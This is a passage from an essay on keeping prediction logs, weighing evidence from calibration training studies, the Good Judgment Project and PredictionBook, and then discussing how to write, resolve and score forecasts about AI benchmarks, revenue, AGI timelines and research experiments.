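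Average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but this average is misleading because errors cancel out in it, as they did in the padded log. If the analysts had become better at judging what they knew, they should have become more confident where they had been underconfident. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident in general. They point out that its examples focus on overconfidence, and that in a premortem people look only for reasons to be less sure.

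The study had no control group. Most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course, so the study can't show how long the change lasted. The course's final module encourages people to record and score their real-world estimates to stay calibrated, but the study didn't test this practice, which amounts to keeping a prediction log.

Stone and Opel's results fit the same pattern. Their feedback group became less confident on both hard and easy slides, which reduced its overconfidence on the hard ones but left it slightly underconfident on the easy ones. Martin and Mandel's null result might fit too. They used the same kind of city comparison on which the analysts had been underconfident. If their participants were also underconfident at the start, advice to be less sure would not have helped.

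Someone who keeps a log risks learning from one kind of question that they are overconfident, then lowering their confidence on every kind. But if they keep a separate table for each subject, they can see which way they err in each, whereas the designers of a course have to guess which way their students err.

### The case for fast feedback

People who think practice improves calibration usually point to weather forecasters, who are famously well calibrated. They state a probability of rain every day and find out the next day whether it rained. Kelly and Mandel also mention racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who get quick feedback and are very well calibrated.

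Besides getting fast feedback, these groups judge the same kind of event thousands of times, and the outcome is rarely in dispute. Weather forecasters also have good models to work from. A personal log might contain one forecast about a visa, one about a friend's wedding and one about an election, with answers arriving months apart. The weather forecasters show that excellent calibration is possible, but not that keeping such a log will produce it.

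A comparison in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) weakens the case further. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the team for which Gwern also forecast, answered questions about world politics that the tournament's organisers had picked to be difficult. In the last week before a question closed, the volunteers' average Brier score was 0.14, close to the 0.13 that weather forecasters achieved for next-day rain. Overall, the volunteers were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely and right 63.3% of the time.

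Moore and colleagues' volunteers were well calibrated from the start, before they could have learned much from feedback. The data therefore give little support to the researchers' suspicion that regular, clear feedback helped.

### Training and experience in the Good Judgment Project

The project is the best evidence on real forecasts because it lasted four years and its researchers randomly assigned people to training. The training, which took an hour at most, taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible and watch for common biases. The version that Moore and colleagues describe also included a short quiz with confidence ratings and feedback.

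Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% respectively. In the first year, a different course that taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases improved scores by 11%, so it is hard to credit the gains to any particular lesson. When trained forecasters later labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts, those that used base rates were more accurate, though this is only a correlation.

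Training also roughly halved overconfidence. Among people who worked alone, Moore and colleagues found an average of 4.3 percentage points without training and 2.0 with it. Most of the difference came from lower confidence, as with the analysts, but the untrained forecasters here needed to be less confident. The effect lasted for the whole forecasting year. The worst remaining errors were at the top of the scale. Across all the groups, forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time and forecasts at 100% only 84%, so just learning not to write 100% would help someone who keeps a log.

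These results are about training. The project provides less evidence about keeping score, because both trained and untrained forecasters could see their Brier scores and ranks. There was no comparison group that forecast for a year without scores.

What it does offer is a comparison between newcomers and people who had already spent a year or more making scored forecasts. If scoring steadily improves judgment, the veterans should have done better. They didn't, at least not by a statistically significant margin, either in Brier score or in calibration. This is more discouraging than it sounds, because the veterans were the people who had met the participation targets and chosen to come back, and one would expect such people to do better even if they had learned nothing. (One thing may have hidden a real gain. In the third year the project took in forecasters from rival teams, so some of the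 apparent newcomers probably had experience of their own.)

Moore and colleagues contradict themselves on whether people's calibration improved within a tournament year. They report in their results that it improved between the beginning and the end of the year, but in their discussion they report no evidence of such improvement.

People who made more forecasts per question scored better in most years. The project's researchers attributed this to practice. But each forecast stood until the person changed it, so those who updated often were also using more recent news, which may partly explain their better scores.

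Volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when. The researchers adjusted for this by comparing each score with the average on the same question, but Hauenstein and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* that these choices still distorted the results. They reanalysed the first two years with item response theory, a statistical method best known from exams, which infers people's ability from their answers. Once they controlled for features of how people had taken part, the benefits of training and of working in teams shrank, mostly vanished or in some cases reversed.

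Barbara Mellers, whose team published the original findings, disagrees. She argues in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that accurate forecasters need skill in choosing questions and timing their forecasts, so a model that removes those skills removes part of what training improves. She has proposed a joint study with her critics in which everyone would answer every question within the same period, which would largely settle the factual side of the dispute.

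Mellers has a point about tournaments, and about jobs in which an analyst can decline a question. For a private log, I think the critics' standard is right, because people can't choose many of the questions that matter in their lives. The reanalysis covers only the first two years, so it doesn't address the smaller gains in the third and fourth, but forecasters could choose their questions in those years too.

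### The record on PredictionBook

PredictionBook comes closest to prediction logging as people actually practise it, because its users wrote many of their own questions and continued only if they wanted to. In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 of these users. At first sight, the results strongly support logging.

| Forecasts made | Users | Average Brier score | Overconfidence |
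|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 48% |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 39% |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 31% |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 22% |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 11% |
| Over 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 6% |

Overconfidence here means how far the group should have moved its forecasts towards 50% to get the best Brier score. With 48% overconfidence, a forecast of 90% should have been about 71%. People who made only one forecast scored barely better than if they had said 50%, and the scores improve with each row down the table.

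But the table compares different people, so it can't show whether anyone improved. Someone who enjoys forecasting and is good at it will tend to make hundreds of forecasts, while someone who gets their first three wrong may never make another. The same pattern appears in *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which looked at forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than others, but repeat forecasters in general were not.

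Overconfidence also explains only part of the gap between one-time and heavy users. Correcting it for each group as a whole improves the one-time users' score from 0.245 to 0.220, still far behind the heavy users. The rest of the gap must come from heavy users knowing more or answering easier questions.

Dillon tested whether individuals improved by comparing the first 50 and last 50 forecasts of people who had made more than 100. Their average Brier score went from 0.153 to 0.156, which is slightly worse, though a difference this small could easily be chance. Their overconfidence didn't fall either.

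Perhaps the heavy users had moved on to harder questions. Dillon checked this by looking at how PredictionBook's users in general had done on the same questions. They scored 0.147 on the questions from the heavy users' first 50 forecasts, slightly better than the heavy users did, and 0.156 on the later questions, the same as the heavy users. So the later questions do look harder, and the heavy users seem to have caught up.

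A reviewer suggested that most of the learning might happen in the first ten forecasts, which would fit what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found. To test this, Dillon took everyone with at least 50 forecasts and compared their first 10 with their next 40. Their score improved from 0.159 to 0.153, while the crowd's score on the same questions improved from 0.145 to 0.142. The heavy users therefore improved by only 0.003 more than the crowd.

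Dillon answered "maybe" when asked whether practice had helped, which seems about right. The gains are tiny and appear only in comparison with a crowd. The crowd's members may have changed between the earlier and later questions, or may have forecast closer to the deadline. Dillon also worried that anyone who tries enough comparisons will eventually find one that shows improvement.

On questions more than a year away, events happened less often than both the heaviest and the lightest users expected, so practice didn't correct this error. Dillon suspects that people neglect base rates when a plausible-sounding event has years in which to happen.

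Comparing users' first and last 50 forecasts could also miss real learning. Many of the heavy users had probably practised elsewhere before joining, so their first 50 forecasts weren't those of beginners. Many of those forecasts also hadn't resolved by the time their last 50 were made, so the users had gone years without feedback on them.

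## How well does logging work for predictions about AI?

Forecasts about AI can be much quicker to check than PredictionBook's long-range questions, because companies publish new test results almost every month. But the tests keep changing, and one surprise about the pace of progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. A log can therefore help people find specific mistakes in their thinking about AI, but it is a poor way to measure their calibration on the subject.

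People log three main kinds of predictions about AI. They forecast model releases and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Every few months, they record when they expect AI to reach some milestone, such as matching human experts at nearly everything. Some researchers also predict the results of their experiments before running them.

### One entry, two defensible answers

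Suppose someone wrote this entry at the start of 2026:

> By 31 December 2026 a public model will score at least 70% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The entry has a date, a number and a named test, so it looks easy to resolve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the prediction seems to have come true.

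However, Claude Fable 5.2 got that score with tools, which for a language model usually means it could search the web and run code. If the forecaster meant what a model can do without them, the 74.2% score isn't enough to decide whether the prediction was right.

The exam's name is ambiguous too. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced the original exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on HLE-Diamond, 68%, so the entry had not yet come true on that version. The 74.2% and the 68% come from different models as well as different questions, so they don't show which version is harder. Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-MultiChoice, which keeps only the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions and lets the model decline to answer.

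Even the word "public" could be disputed. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If only Mythos had passed 70%, the forecaster would have had to decide whether it counted as public.

A better entry would be:

> By 31 December 2026, a developer will have published a score of at least 70% on the full Humanity's Last Exam, using the question set current on the day I write this. The model may use tools, but it must be available to any paying customer by the deadline. The developer's own figure counts.

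Claude Fable 5.2 makes this version of the prediction true. A forecaster who cares about ability without tools can add a second entry that excludes them and give it its own probability. The forecaster has to do this before the results arrive, because anyone who rewrites the entry on 10 November already knows which wording came true. In January nobody could have excluded HLE-Diamond by name, but specifying the question set by date has the same effect.

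Who runs the test matters, because companies and outside testers can get different results. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's model o3 scored about 25% in the company's internal tests. Its best score in Epoch AI's own tests was about 18.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Forecasts about releases need the same care. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run), with 46 points on its index, although its developer hadn't released the weights yet. The best models that people could download scored 32. Someone who had predicted that an open-weights model would reach 40 by the end of October could have marked the entry true or false, depending on whether they counted Kimi K3.1 Pro.

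### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

The largest graded set of recent AI forecasts comes from AI Digest, a project of Sage, the charity behind Fatebook. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people answered at least some of its questions about the coming year between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were not typical of the public, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

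Seven of the eleven questions asked for a number. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
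| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench. For SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores tend to climb quickly towards the ceiling once they start rising. The Cybench forecasts were too low partly because many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

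These unusually bullish forecasters made their largest error on revenue, which they underestimated by nearly half. This was partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' total was closer to $6.4 billion. But many people expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The other four questions asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. If one person had made these forecasts, their Brier score would be 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions about one company's ratings are very little evidence. The fourth question, on persuasion,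 became unanswerable in April when OpenAI dropped the category.

Individual forecasters can learn more from their own lists of predictions. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, graded her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, could see which of his assumptions to fix because he had written down a number. He had predicted AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. He expected the horizon on programming tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times the one measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models on a wider mix of tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he puts the real ratio at about 20 and says that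 his old predictions make the error clear.

A long narrative is harder to grade. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

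They got 65% by averaging over categories, and 75% when they averaged over individual predictions instead. Their published graph of coding time horizons contained an error, so there are two versions of that forecast. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as the curve their model should have produced. Their overall estimate rose as more data arrived, and by August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

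The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Its team has graded 69 of its year-ahead forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The full hit rate is 48%, but the forecasts had no stated probabilities, so readers can't tell whether they were well calibrated.

### Why thirty entries may be worth three

AI Digest also invited people to give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. The right answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of those for revenue. The average over the seven numerical questions was 77%, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. However, all 111 revenue ranges depended on a single outcome, and many of those that missed would have been right if revenue had grown more slowly.

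Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a person who misjudges the pace of AI progress will get many entries in their log wrong at once. OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest's survey was still open, and the highest known scores rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. The median FrontierMath forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high.

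A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let the error on each entry be the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the stated probability. Suppose there are n entries, their errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With m independent entries it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

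m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 30 entries with a correlation of 0.3, this is 30/9.7, or about three.

Suppose the forecaster gave all 30 entries a 70% chance. If the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster's success rate would typically fall within about 8 percentage points of 70%. With a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes, the typical gap is about 26 points, so it would be unremarkable for 45% or 95% of the entries to come true in a year.

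Adding more entries of the same sort hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.3, 300 entries are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.33. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and at 0.1 the original 30 entries would be worth about eight. A forecaster can't work out the true correlation from one year's results, because all the entries depend on what happened that year.

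Logging works better when the questions depend on different things, such as laws, public opinion and company finances, and when the forecaster continues for several years. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* has questions about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. A person who copies these questions into a log can also compare their answers with other people's.

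The correlation also affects what a forecaster should learn from a bad year. If nine predictions fail because models improved faster than expected, the forecaster probably made a single mistake about the pace of improvement. They should revise that estimate rather than conclude that they are overconfident about nine different subjects.

### Keeping a record of one's timeline

Many of the AI forecasts that people care about most won't resolve for years. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions: three are on track, one is clearly wrong, two are open, and two are too early to grade. So after two years, only the prediction that open-source models would fade had a firm verdict, since the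 predictions on track could still fail.

Forecasters can get earlier feedback by also predicting intermediate events. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says intermediate predictions would have made it better. The post then restates the prediction in checkable terms and gives it about a 6% chance.

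Forecasters can also record snapshots of their timelines, which are dated records of when they expect a milestone to arrive. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* has a table with years of snapshots from two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Each snapshot gives the forecaster's median for AGI, the year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived.

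| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Their disagreement shrank from 31 years to about four, mostly because Lifland changed his forecast. Between 2021 and April 2025 he revised his median five times, each time to an earlier date. A run like this suggests that a forecaster may be reacting too slowly. If you expect to give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance next year, you should already give it 40% today. A median is harder to judge this way, because each year without AGI pushes it later even if the forecaster has learned nothing else, so it helps to record the probability for a fixed date as well.

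The record has gaps that a better log would have prevented. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he changed his median in January 2024, or again in mid-2024. Kokotajlo has no numbers from before 2018, and he reconstructed his 2018 median, 2070, from his old Metaculus forecast, which gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040. Newspapers later made his change of mind look bigger than it was by comparing 2027, the most likely year in an old forecast, with a newer median. A snapshot should therefore include the milestone, whether the date is a median, and a line on the reasons for the forecast.

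In 2026 the group's forecasts began moving earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August his median was November 2027, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 90% chance by October 2070. The group wrote that its timelines had not changed much and that it felt somewhat more confident.

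A much larger revision came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model-based forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

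The forecasters could already see that one of their predictions was wrong, even though the milestones they cared about had not arrived. Without the August forecast, they could easily have remembered expecting something like this. Now they have to accept that either something unlikely happened or their model is flawed, and they have listed some possible flaws without reaching a firm conclusion. METR's figure is uncertain, though. METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the August model would look much better if it were at the low end.

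In the update, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of them, and he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are changing their minds too quickly. METR's report is about AI speeding up AI research, but Tadepalli points out that such research might still not produce systems that beat experts at everything else, for instance because data from other fields is hard to collect. More computing power for experiments could also explain some of the acceleration.

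This dispute is a good reason to log the milestones separately. One entry could cover the speed-up in research, another an AI that replaces AI researchers, and a third an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The group gives the last of these a 35–65% chance before 2028, so that entry will resolve fairly soon. If such an AI arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo's revisions during 2025 will have moved him away from the truth, but if it takes until the mid-2030s, the revision of November 2026 will have been the mistake.

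### Guessing the result of an experiment

Researchers can get much faster feedback by forecasting their own experiments, which often finish within hours or days. A research team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, added Fatebook to its Slack to do this. *Fatebook for Slack* describes how one person posts a question and everyone in the channel can add a probability.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) points out that researchers could save labour and computing power by trying the most promising ideas first, if they could predict results without running the experiments. People usually develop an intuition for this through experience. A log makes that experience easier to learn from because it guards against hindsight bias.

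Social scientists have used the same safeguard. Vivalt's *Forecasting research results* describes an experiment in which Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid people in various ways to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Before revealing the results, the researchers collected predictions of how the payment schemes would compare.

An entry about an experiment should specify the measurement and the size of the effect. "The new training data will help" is too open to interpretation. A more precise entry is "The new training data will raise accuracy on the held-out test by at least three points, averaged over five runs", which a researcher might give a 60% probability. If everyone on the team gives it 3%, they may decide to run something else first. If their estimates differ widely, they can discuss why before spending the money.

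Forecasts about experiments on the same model are correlated. Ten experiments can all fail because of one mistaken idea about how the model works, so a researcher's success rate on a single project is weak evidence of calibration. Researchers also have some control over the outcome. Someone who predicted success can keep changing the settings until the experiment succeeds, so researchers should specify in the log entry which run counts.
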